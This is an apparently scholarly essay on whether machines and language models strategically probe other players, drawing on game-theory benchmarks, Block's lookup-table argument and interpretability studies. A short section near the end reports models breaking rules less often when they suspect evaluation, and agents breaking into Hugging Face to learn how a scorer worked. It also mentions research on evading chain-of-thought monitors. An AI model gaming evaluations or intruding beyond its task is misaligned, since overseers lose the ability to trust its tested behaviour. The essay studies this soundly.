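Most of the six changes to the parcel machine are weak evidence by themselves. A programmer could easily make a fixed-rule tester stop asking when the queue gets long, question only people, or replace any question that a sign gives away. Banning the usual question is the best single change if the machine has no list of spare questions. The machine could still choose a good replacement by luck. If one in ten of the available questions would work, a random choice would succeed one time in ten, but random choices would succeed after three unrelated bans in a row only one time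 in a thousand.

Combining changes makes a stronger test when the changes call for different responses. Suppose labels show the sender's name, and the experimenter can put a red or a blue screen between the callers and the shelves. The machine has looked through both screens with its own camera and could read the labels only through the red one. No caller has stood behind either screen before. The machine then faces four new situations, and the experimenter records only its first response to each.

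| New situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| Callers wait behind the red screen | Replace the question |
| Callers wait behind the blue screen | Keep the question |
| The parcel contains prescription glasses | Drop the question |
| A sign tells callers that they will have to name the sender | Replace the question |

A machine that follows a fixed rule, or that has a behaviour model with no relevant records, would keep the question every time and be right in one of the four cases. A machine that replaced its question whenever anything changed would be right in two. One with a model of goals and beliefs should be right in every case except the sign, and one with a nested model should be right in all four. A machine that chose at random between keeping, replacing and dropping the question would get all four right once in 81 attempts on average.

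The experiment needs the blue screen, though it is easy to leave out because the right response to it is to do nothing new. Without it, a machine that becomes suspicious of any unfamiliar object near the shelves would look as if it had worked out what callers could read. A log of what the machine consulted would also help, because it should have looked back at its own camera pictures before deciding about the screens. The designer must not know the four situations beforehand, or they could have written the right response to each into the code.

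Failure would be harder to interpret than success. A machine might recognise that thieves can read through the red screen and still keep its question, because thieves are rare in that building and a new question would confuse the residents. Before concluding that the machine can't reason about callers, the experimenter should make thieves common enough, and the parcels valuable enough, that a better question is worth the trouble.

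## What language models do when they face other players

The parcel experiment works only if nobody has given the machine the right responses beforehand. That is hard to guarantee for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models to predict text, including detective stories, poker manuals and guides to interviewing job applicants. The text very probably also includes Axelrod's description of TESTER and many discussions of Nagel's guessing game. A model that opens a prisoner's dilemma by defecting may have worked out that this will reveal whether the other player is a pushover, or it may be repeating a trick from its training text.

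A model may reproduce a test from such accounts (a memorised test) or work one out from what the other party wants and knows (a derived test). The two can look identical, and a memorised test can even come with a good explanation, because people have written down their reasons as well as their moves. The model would still be repeating someone else's reasoning, just as TESTER followed Gladstein's.

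*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two findings that suggest models rely heavily on recall. Models performed much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with games whose payoffs were drawn at random. When researchers changed the payoffs of familiar games, models kept playing the textbook strategy even though it was no longer right. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, for example, cutting the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2 makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator. A model that expects its partner to cooperate and still defects is using the strategy for the original game.

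Some recall does not count against strategic reasoning. Someone who learns from a book that a good question is hard for an impostor to answer still deserves credit for thinking of one for an unfamiliar kind of impostor.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A player who can predict a partner's next move may still fail to use the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and measure it by the share of correct predictions. They call the ability to adapt to others functional theory of mind and measure it by regret, the score that the best replies would have earned minus the player's actual score.

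Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random has a regret of about 1 per round. The last column below gives the regret each player would have had by acting on its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
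|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama 2 70B almost always predicted its opponent's next move correctly but scored barely better than chance. It gave its predictions and moves in response to separate prompts, so nothing made it connect the two. It played each move about equally often, which is the game's equilibrium strategy but a poor way to play against a player who always picks rock.

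These models date from 2023, and several generations have appeared since. The winning program kept only a table of past results, so adapting in this sense requires only a behaviour model. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by what it achieves, not how the player does it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes a gap between knowing and doing, in which models' predictions don't consistently guide their actions.

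One way to narrow the gap is to make a model predict before it moves. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried this with the inspection game. An employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee wants to shirk only if the employer doesn't inspect. The employer was a program designed to anticipate the employee's choices, including how the employee would react to it. The researchers had 67 people and about 50 copies of each model play the employee for 150 rounds. People averaged about 27 points.

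| Model | Points, ordinary prompt | Points, predicting first | Accuracy of its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Below chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | About chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Above chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested | not tested |

With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in at least 95% of rounds, so an employer that anticipated this could easily punish them. Predicting the employer's move first helped every model that tried it. But Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss, so good prediction can't explain its 8-point gain. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often generally scored higher, and the prediction prompt may have helped Gemini partly by making it less predictable.

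Without any special prompt, GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, did about as well as people. A nested mathematical model, in which the employee considers how its own move will influence the employer, fitted GPT-5's choices best. However, that model underestimated how often GPT-5 would switch, predicting 43% of rounds when it switched in 53%.

### Do models change their depth of reasoning?

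On the level-k scale, a player should reason exactly one level deeper than its opponent. Against an unknown opponent, it has to infer the right depth from the opponent's moves. Sohail and colleagues tested whether language models can do this by having them play rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2. They replaced the names of the moves with letters so that the models couldn't rely on habits tied to the words.

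GPT-5 scored more than people did against all three programs. Its average score rose by about 0.06 points a round for each extra level of sophistication in its opponent, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. In round-by-round estimates of reasoning depth, GPT-5 was most often one level above its opponent, whichever program it faced. People clearly managed this only against the level 0 program.

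Nobody told GPT-5 its opponent's level, so it must have learned something from the play. But the comparison with people is uneven. People had three seconds a move and faced all three programs in turn, so they may have carried expectations from one to the next, while each copy of GPT-5 faced a single program and had a written record of the match. The estimates of depth are also uncertain. They leave out the 45% of rounds in which no level clearly stood out, and players whose estimated depth was right more often did not score significantly higher.

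In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found no such adjustment in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. Teo tested six sizes, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), under 360 combinations of settings. In the main game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6, while the group receives 1.6 in total.

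People start by contributing about half their tokens and give about 0.9 fewer each round. Models of every size kept their contributions level or raised them slightly. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has linked to that type of game and keeps it without updating its view of the other players.

Flat contributions are weak evidence that the models ignored the other players, because the models were playing with copies of themselves. Suppose every player gives 4 tokens plus 60% of what the others gave on average in the last round. If everyone starts at 10 tokens, contributions will stay at 10, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, even though each player is responding to the others in every round. The largest model did respond in roughly this way when Teo told it what others had given and asked for its own contribution.

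The last round is more informative, because giving can no longer encourage later cooperation. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, so it took some account of the future. But when Teo told it that the final round had come, it kept giving as before in all but one setting. A player would behave this way if it had learned that open-ended games call for more cooperation but hadn't worked out what the last round meant. Newer models may differ, as Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which larger models did defect in the last round.

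Teo's results from Nagel's guessing game show how hard it is to infer a model's level of reasoning from its guess. The largest model guessed 44.4 in almost every run. That falls between level 0 and level 1 if reasoning starts from 50, but it is exactly two steps if reasoning starts from 100, since it is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. A 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when Teo heavily compressed its parameters to save memory, and about 44.5 with lighter compression. The guess near 0 was therefore a side effect of the compression rather than a sign of the very deep reasoning it would normally suggest.

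### Games that nobody has written about

One remedy for memorisation is to invent games, but Zhang and Sarkar point out another problem. In many games, different depths of reasoning lead to the same move. Suppose two players must divide ten items and get nothing if they claim more than ten between them. If a level 0 player claims six, a level 1 player claims the remaining four, and a level 2 player also claims six. An observer who sees a claim of six can't tell level 0 from level 2.

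Zhang and Sarkar therefore built games in which each level has its own move. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each names a number from 1 to 20 and receives that number as a basic payoff. A player earns a bonus of 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right-hand neighbour. If level 0 players say 20, the best replies at successive levels are 17, 14 and 11. A model that kept subtracting 3 would then say 8, but the best reply is 18, because 18 + 3 = 21 beats 8 + 10 = 18.

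The researchers tested four models from 2026: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the developers have since released newer models. In one condition, the researchers told the models in words how deeply the opponent reasoned. The models handled this accurately up to ten levels, well beyond the depths that people usually reach. Most of their errors came from taking the wrong number of steps, and they rarely miscalculated a best reply.

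In the other condition, a model got no description of the opponent but could look up 30 of its earlier moves, some of them noisy. Accuracy fell sharply, and much further in some games than in others. A tester is usually in this position, because it has to infer what the other party is like from how that party acts. Models that explicitly considered the opponent's thinking did substantially better. Even in this condition, the experimenters chose the evidence and the models only had to interpret it.

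In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) used a generator that can produce new card games. They selected 50 and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. In one game, players hold three cards from an eight-card deck and bet. They may then peek at an opponent's card, at a 50% risk of losing a chip, before they bet again and simultaneously choose to press, hold or bluff. The game is new, so no model can have memorised the solution, although general lessons from poker could still help.

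GPT-6 Astra came first, scoring 0.72 chips a game above the average model, but its lead over GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro was too small to be sure of. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.45 above average, and the much older Llama 3.3 70B came last at 2.56 below. Anthropic and Google have since announced newer models than the ones tested. In the 27 games that the researchers could solve exactly, the strongest models did about as well as perfect play would guarantee, which recall of particular games can't explain.

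Strong play of this kind does not necessarily require reasoning about the opponent. An equilibrium strategy, like Deep Blue's search, needs no beliefs about the particular opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues report that the best models had their largest advantage in games that required planning ahead, and that reasoning about the opponent did not yet help. But each match was a single deal against an anonymous opponent, with no memory of earlier deals, so the models had almost no chance to learn about an opponent and use what they learned.

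In a further experiment, the opponents were fixed programs, and telling a model the program's strategy raised its results by about 0.7 chips a game. A free test that fully revealed the strategy would have been worth roughly the same to the models. They could evidently use information about an opponent when it was given to them, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have tried to obtain it themselves.

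### Notes at the poker table

Longer matches give players more time to study each other. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet play 20 sessions of 100 poker hands against one another. In half the sessions, the copies could write notes and read them in later hands. They received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

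The researchers graded the copies' models of their opponents from 0 to 5, on a scale separate from level-k. A label such as "aggressive player" scored 2, a prediction of what an opponent would do in a given situation scored 3, and a nested model, which includes what the opponent believes about the copy, scored 5. Copies with notes usually reached 3 and sometimes 5, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Copies without notes stayed at 0 in every session. Bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold appeared in 18% of hands with notes and advice, in 12% with notes alone, and in none without notes.

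The complete separation is less impressive than it looks, because the grades were based largely on the notes. A copy that wasn't allowed to write notes had little chance to show that it was modeling its opponents, even if it was. Training may also partly explain the content of the notes. Poker players often write about what their opponents think of them, and even the copies that received no strategy advice had presumably read a lot of poker writing.

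Of the 56 labels in the players' notes that the researchers could check, 55% described the opponent's behaviour correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. Players did tend to use stronger descriptions for opponents who differed more from the rest of the table. After writing a label, players changed their behaviour about twice as much as players without notes did around an arbitrary point, but the difference was not significant in one of the statistical tests. All the players were copies of one model, so the opponents may not have differed much. Lin and Hou recommend repeating the experiment with a mixture of models.

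*Poker Arena* (2026) scores both what a model does and what it says, because two players can take the same action for unrelated reasons. Half the score depends on how much a model's play varies between opponents, and half on how specifically it describes them, as judged by three other models. A model that varied its play at random and wrote convincing descriptions could do fairly well on both halves. The score would be stronger evidence if it included a check of whether a model that described an opponent as easy to bluff then bluffed that opponent more often. Even then, the model might not have bluffed for the reason it gave.

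### When the measurement is wrong

Some reported findings about models' strategies came from errors in the experiments. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) rechecked their earlier study of 1,855 games between seven models. They had limited the length of each answer, and some models reached the limit before naming a move. The software then filled in a fixed move without reporting it. These substitutions invalidated the published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and contaminated results from every game.

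They had also compared the models with the wrong standard. In their bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. A player who challenges a claim gains 4 if it was a bluff and loses 2 if it was honest, so challenging breaks even when one claim in three is a bluff:

1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

In the study's equilibrium, players bluff just often enough to make challengers indifferent about whether to challenge. Players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and the rest are honest, so players with 3 or less bluff two-thirds of the time. The first version of the study put this figure at 34% because it used payoffs that differed from those in the actual game. By that standard, a model that bluffed at the right rate would have looked far too deceptive.

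In the corrected data, models bluffed at rates from 11% to 73%. The assumption that each model has its own fixed tendency to bluff predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium theory Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried. Rewording the game's description raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to about 65% but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Haiku's rate could have stayed steady because it was responding to the payoffs or because it has a fixed tendency to bluff. Changing the payoffs while keeping the wording the same would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku are both small models, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

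Rankings can also mislead. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 76 teams submitted 944 programs built on language models. One of the four games was Secret Mafia, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the villains among them. A few programs made so many illegal moves that others could rise in the rankings by outlasting them. A high rank in that game was therefore poor evidence that a program could judge whom to trust. The rankings for a three-player prisoner's dilemma were more reliable.

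### Whom models trust, and whether they check

Much of the evidence on models' trust in people comes from giving them written descriptions. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, ran 43,200 simulated trials with five models, varying how competent, kind and honest a person seemed. The models' trust mostly depended on these qualities, broadly as people's does. In some cases it also depended on the person's age, religion or gender, especially where money was involved. The models tested are no longer the newest. They also saw only the signs the researchers had chosen and could not ask the person questions.

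A repeated game lets a model test the other player. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had six models play one another in a "trust game", a prisoner's dilemma that may end after any round. The models were Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max, and most of these families now have newer models. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

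Suppose a match lasts ten rounds on average. Defecting once and then adapting, as in the look-ahead example, scores an average of 1.7 points less than steady cooperation against tit for tat, and 9.1 points more against an unconditional cooperator. If those are the only two types, this probe is worthwhile when more than about 16% of partners cooperate unconditionally. A model that probes for this reason should stop when told that unconditional cooperators are rarer than that.

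The benchmark's main score is each model's average payoff, which doesn't show whether the model tests its partners before acting. A high average may come from good probing, steady cooperation or generous partners. Counting defections wouldn't be enough either, because a defection may be a probe or plain greed. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to check whether the model's next moves depended on the partner's reaction.

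Yue and colleagues also measured how well models choose questions. Each model had 20 turns to explain a strange short story by asking yes-or-no questions of a judge that knew the answer. No model solved any of the 46 puzzles without asking questions. With questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% and Qwen3 Max solved 4%. These models were not very good at finding things out even though the judge had no reason to mislead them, and questioning someone who might lie should be harder.

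None of these researchers set out to test whether a model would probe a partner unprompted. The story puzzles require questions, and the card game with peeking lists it among the legal moves. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, mention another benchmark, RevengeBench, that probes opponents to reconstruct their strategies, but that reconstruction is the benchmark's purpose. The evidence that models can interpret and use information about others is therefore much better than the evidence that they look for it on their own.

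The system that Gu and colleagues built could be adapted to fill this gap. It takes a description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and creates games that give models a reason to show it, along with matched control games. Gu and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max Prime and Grok 4.7) on six behaviours, none of which was probing. Models attempted the behaviour in 45% of games on average, and the changes to the games raised attempts by about 11% over the controls. To test for probing, an experimenter could create matched games that differ only in whether knowing the partner's type would affect later payoffs. The partner would also have to be believable. Human reviewers found fully scripted opponents realistic in 13 of 30 games, compared with 29 of 30 when a language model handled part of the opponent's behaviour.

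### Conduct outside games

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and that they covertly broke rules less often when they believed this. Models may suspect a test only because the situation resembles tests described in their training text. Behaving better as a result could involve a view of what the testers want, or just a habit that training rewarded. In August 2026 METR, which also evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Investigating a scorer is a kind of testing, but it doesn't require a model of any person unless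 the agents also consider what the scorer's designers intended or would notice.

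## Whether behaviour alone could settle the question

An experimenter who changes the conditions of a test hopes that nobody has given the machine the right responses in advance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had given it every right response in advance.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it keeps only the conversations that match all three lines so far, and it repeats this process until the hour is up. The machine always replies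 sensibly, yet in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any good pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Two systems could respond alike to anything anybody might say to them even if only one of them were thinking. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, White against one and Black against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other.

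Block accepts that a machine designed to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. He thinks the table has none because its makers chose each reply.

A machine could also test others by following a table. The parcel machine's table might list the next question to ask for every possible history of notices, screens, queues and callers' remarks. The machine would replace its question when callers stood behind the red screen and keep it when they stood behind the blue one, without considering what a thief could read. The 64-entry table that won a large prisoner's dilemma tournament is a small working example.

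But somebody or something has to fill in the entries. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that a fair version of the example must not rely on sentient beings acting out a response to every possible input. If psychologists had worked through every situation in the lobby, they would have done the strategic reasoning themselves, just as Gladstein did it for TESTER.

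### How big the table would be

A table that gives a move for every possible sequence of an opponent's moves needs 1,023 entries for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and about 1.6 × 10^60 for a 200-round one.

Conversation would require an even larger table. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10^15 meaningful English sentences of 20 words, so a caller could say 10^45 different sequences of three to the parcel machine. At one bit per entry and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the table would fill about 70% of the Sun's volume. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds about 1.6 × 10^13 bits, too few for a table covering even the caller's first sentence.

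In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) estimated how long a conversation such a table could sustain. People speak at about 200 words a minute, and Shieber estimated that each word carries about 5 bits of information, or nearly 17 bits a second. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations. A table the size of the universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that physicists recognise, could sustain 37 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times older, and so ten times wider, would add less than a second. A store one mile in radius, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could sustain under six seconds.

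Block expected this objection. He estimates that an hour's conversation would need 10^1500 recorded strings, but replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a fair defence of his conclusion, but it is little help to an observer in the lobby, who wants to know what kind of machine is asking the questions and can rule out the kinds that could not exist.

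*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how several critics answered a similar thought experiment. They argued that to explain how a compact program, rather than a lookup table, could keep up a conversation, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this answer extremely interesting, but he is reluctant to conclude that a program's size could decide whether it is sentient.

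The argument from size works only if the experimenter could have posed a great many situations. The parcel experiment had four, which a four-entry table could cover. Suppose the lobby has 30 features, each of which may be present or absent. That gives over a billion combinations, each of which may call for a different response. The experimenter picks 20 of them at random after the machine is finished. If the machine's table covered half the combinations and it guessed among three responses for the rest, it would be right two-thirds of the time. It would get all 20 right about 3 times in 10,000.

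Even a perfect score would rule out only a lookup table of memorised responses. Block points out that a much smaller store of conversations could be combined with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program, which picked out words such as "father" and responded with a stock question. A behaviour model is also compact and can handle many new cases. Success under new conditions is therefore strong evidence against memorised responses, but weaker evidence about which compact process produced it.

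### When prediction is enough

For Dennett, behaviour may be enough to settle the question, because a system has beliefs and desires in the sense that matters if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. He calls Deep Blue an intentional system, and he doesn't mean this as a provisional description until somebody looks inside.

Dennett credits Deep Blue, rather than its chief designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, with beating Kasparov. Hsu did not find the winning moves, and we can congratulate him only as we might congratulate Kasparov's teachers. Dennett also thinks that a mind need not have acquired its contents in the usual way. If programmers could write HAL a complete set of false memories by hand, it would have the same abilities as a machine that had lived through the events, and he thinks it would deserve the same moral standing.

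A common objection to crediting a machine with beliefs whenever doing so helps us predict its behaviour is that even a thermostat would qualify. We can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is 18. But the criterion is harder to meet when the predictions have to hold in new conditions. If we suppose that TESTER wants to exploit soft opponents and works out which ones are soft, we can predict many of its moves, but we would wrongly expect it not to apologise to a player that defects every time. Similarly, an observer who supposed that a fixed-rule parcel machine wanted to stop thieves and knew what they could read would predict only one of its four responses correctly.

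Applied this way, Dennett's criterion requires the same experiments as before and leads to much the same conclusions. He and Block would disagree about a machine that passed every experiment but turned out to be a lookup table, though Shieber's calculations suggest that nobody will ever encounter one. The disagreement that matters in practice is about compact machines, where two different processes might support the same predictions for as long as anyone tested them.

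### The simpler explanation

Animal psychologists have a rule for such cases, known as Morgan's canon. C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the field, advised against explaining an action by a higher psychological process if a lower one could fairly account for it. Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, describes two readings of the rule. On the stronger reading, a researcher should assume the lower process until evidence rules it out. On the weaker one, which Buckner adopts, a result that either process could explain leaves the question open. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, likewise argues that people have misread the canon as a blanket condemnation of mental explanations.

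The weaker reading fits Bayes' rule, since a test that both processes were equally likely to produce favours neither. An observer may still favour the simpler process from the start, but needs a reason to. Language models give one, because researchers have found models playing the textbook strategy after a change in payoffs had made it wrong.

Buckner himself objects that sceptics define an ability by an exaggerated idea of how well people perform, and then find that animals lack it. He calls this anthropofabulation, a mixture of anthropocentrism and confabulation. In the dispute over whether chimpanzees represent what others see, he argues that sceptics require the reliability and generality of the best human performance. Yet Povinelli, a leading sceptic, has conceded that people don't use this kind of reasoning in most everyday dealings with one another.

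Buckner also points out that an unreliable representation can be sensible. Suppose that a dominant animal is angry in 5% of encounters, that failing to flee from an angry one does a subordinate 100 units of harm, and that fleeing needlessly does 1. The subordinate has an internal anger signal that switches on in 90% of angry encounters and 30% of calm ones. When the signal is on, the dominant animal is calm about 86% of the time. But fleeing whenever it is on leads to an average of 0.785 units of harm per encounter (0.5 from missed anger and 0.285 from needless fleeing), compared with 0.95 for always fleeing and 5 for never fleeing. An observer who saw all those false alarms might wrongly conclude that the subordinate had no grasp of anger.

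In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner extends the complaint to machines. Critics say that neural networks need far too much data, are easily fooled, can't be interpreted, and pursue rewards without solving the real problem. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning also draws on more examples than people usually assume, that human decisions are opaque too, and that people notoriously chase rewards in the wrong way.

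This objection makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that any machine passes. It does imply that experimenters should give people the same test before deciding what a failure means. Few of Nagel's students reasoned three steps ahead in the guessing game, so stopping at two doesn't show that a machine can't reason about others. If most human receptionists also kept asking for the sender's name after it was posted on a noticeboard, the parcel machine's failure to change its question would be weaker evidence against strategic reasoning.

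### What to look for inside

In *2001*, Dave Bowman tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions, but that it is programmed that way to make it easier to talk to. Dennett notes that this could mean two things. HAL might have stock emotional phrases that it inserts at suitable moments. Or it might have internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions, such as variables that shift its attention and change its priorities across dozens of processes at once.

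A machine "programmed to test people" could fit either description. To support the second, a researcher would need to find something inside the machine that represents the other party's type or beliefs. This representation should change as evidence comes in, as a posterior does. If the researcher edits only this representation, the machine's decision about whether to test should change to match.

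In the taxi example with equal gains and losses, the question was worth asking only when the driver's belief that the passenger was good was between 0.25 and 0.875. Suppose a researcher could set that belief directly inside a machine that decided whom to pick up.

| Belief that the researcher sets | Machine that weighs what the answer is worth | Machine that asks whenever it is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
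| 0.10 | Refuses without asking | Asks |
| 0.50 | Asks | Asks |
| 0.95 | Accepts without asking | Accepts without asking |

An edit that merely damaged the machine might also stop it from asking, so the researcher should check that an equally large edit elsewhere has no such effect. To test for a nested model, the researcher would edit the machine's record of what the caller expects. If the edit made the machine represent the caller as having read the sign about naming the sender, the machine should switch to another question even though there was no sign.

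### Beliefs inside neural networks

Researchers have begun to find representations that meet parts of this standard. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the behaviour of two simple agents. Each agent had a hidden state and reacted to the other's last action. An ideal observer would keep a probability for each possible state of each agent and update it after every action.

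A simple linear formula recovered the ideal observer's beliefs almost perfectly from a trained network's internal activity, accounting for at least 99.2% of their variation. The beliefs about each agent also occupied a separate part of the activity, which saves space. If each agent has three states and the second has three possible actions, tracking every combination takes up to 26 numbers, while tracking the agents separately takes no more than 10.

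Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different sequence. This moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way from their unedited values to what the ideal observer would have predicted from the new belief. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. Replacement worked less well for some of the pairs of agents they tried. The networks were also trained only for this task. The agents were automata with no goals, so the beliefs were about hidden states, much like a tester's beliefs about a type, and not about what another party believes.

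*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how three ready-made language models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, track characters' beliefs. The models read short stories, such as one in which two restaurant workers each fill a container with a drink, unaware of what the other is doing. The models then had to say what one of the workers believes a container holds.

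The models appear to label each character, object and drink by its order of appearance, and store the labels for a character and an object alongside the matching drink. To answer the question, a model uses the character and the object to find the label of the right drink ("second", say), then uses that label to retrieve the word for the drink. If the story mentions that one worker can see the other, the model retrieves what the observed worker did and adds it to what the observer knows.

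To check this, Prakash and colleagues copied internal states from one story into another. In one example, the original answer was "coffee", the second drink in its story, and the answer to the other story was "tea", the first drink in that one. Copying the state from a late layer of a 70-billion-parameter model changed the answer to "tea". This worked in all 80 cases they tried. Copying it from certain middle layers changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. "Beer" was the first drink in the original story, so the copied state must have carried the label "first" rather than the word "tea". There would be no reason to expect this result if the model were looking up memorised answers in a table.

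The experiment used only stories that the model answered correctly, 80 in all, so it shows how the model succeeds but not how often. The step for visibility depends on who could observe whom, which is the distinction that a model of beliefs needs to make. This counts against the objection that the model only tracks which words belong together, as it might for the contents of labelled drawers, although Prakash and colleagues do regard the mechanism as a general one for recalling information. However, the characters weren't players facing the model, and nothing in the task gave it a reason to test them.

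A model can also represent something without acting on it. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and finds that the later stages of training change how models read out what they represent. Joining the early layers of a model from one stage of training to the later layers from another helps to locate the change. A model that tests others would fail in an equivalent way if it represented a caller as a probable thief and handed over the parcel anyway.

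No published experiment described here shows that editing a model's belief about another player changes whether it probes that player, but the methods needed to test this exist. A researcher could train a linear formula to read a language model's estimate of its partner's type during a repeated trust game, then set that estimate to low, middling and high values and count how often the model probes its partner at each one.

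### What a stated motive is worth

A quicker method is to ask the model why it ran the test, or to read the reasoning that many models now write before they act. It is uncertain how far that text reflects the computation behind a choice, and the best-known evidence comes from older models.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer the model would not have chosen without the hint.

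A model's explanations after the fact can be wrong in a different way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the rough size of the total while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but had learned to do it separately. A model could similarly have learned from poker manuals how to explain a probe.

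People can also give false explanations of their own choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position could have affected them. By Buckner's point about fair comparisons, a false explanation doesn't show that a machine or a shopper had no reasons.

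Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalises a choice from reasoning that carries out the computation. A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything down. But working out what a thief would expect a resident to know may take several steps, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write some of them down.

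Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence a stated motive adds. Suppose a model that worked out its test itself would write "I'm asking in order to find out whether you can be trusted" 90% of the time, and a model repeating a memorised test would write it 60% of the time. An observer who began with even odds should then be only 60% sure that the model worked out the test, even after reading such an explicit statement.

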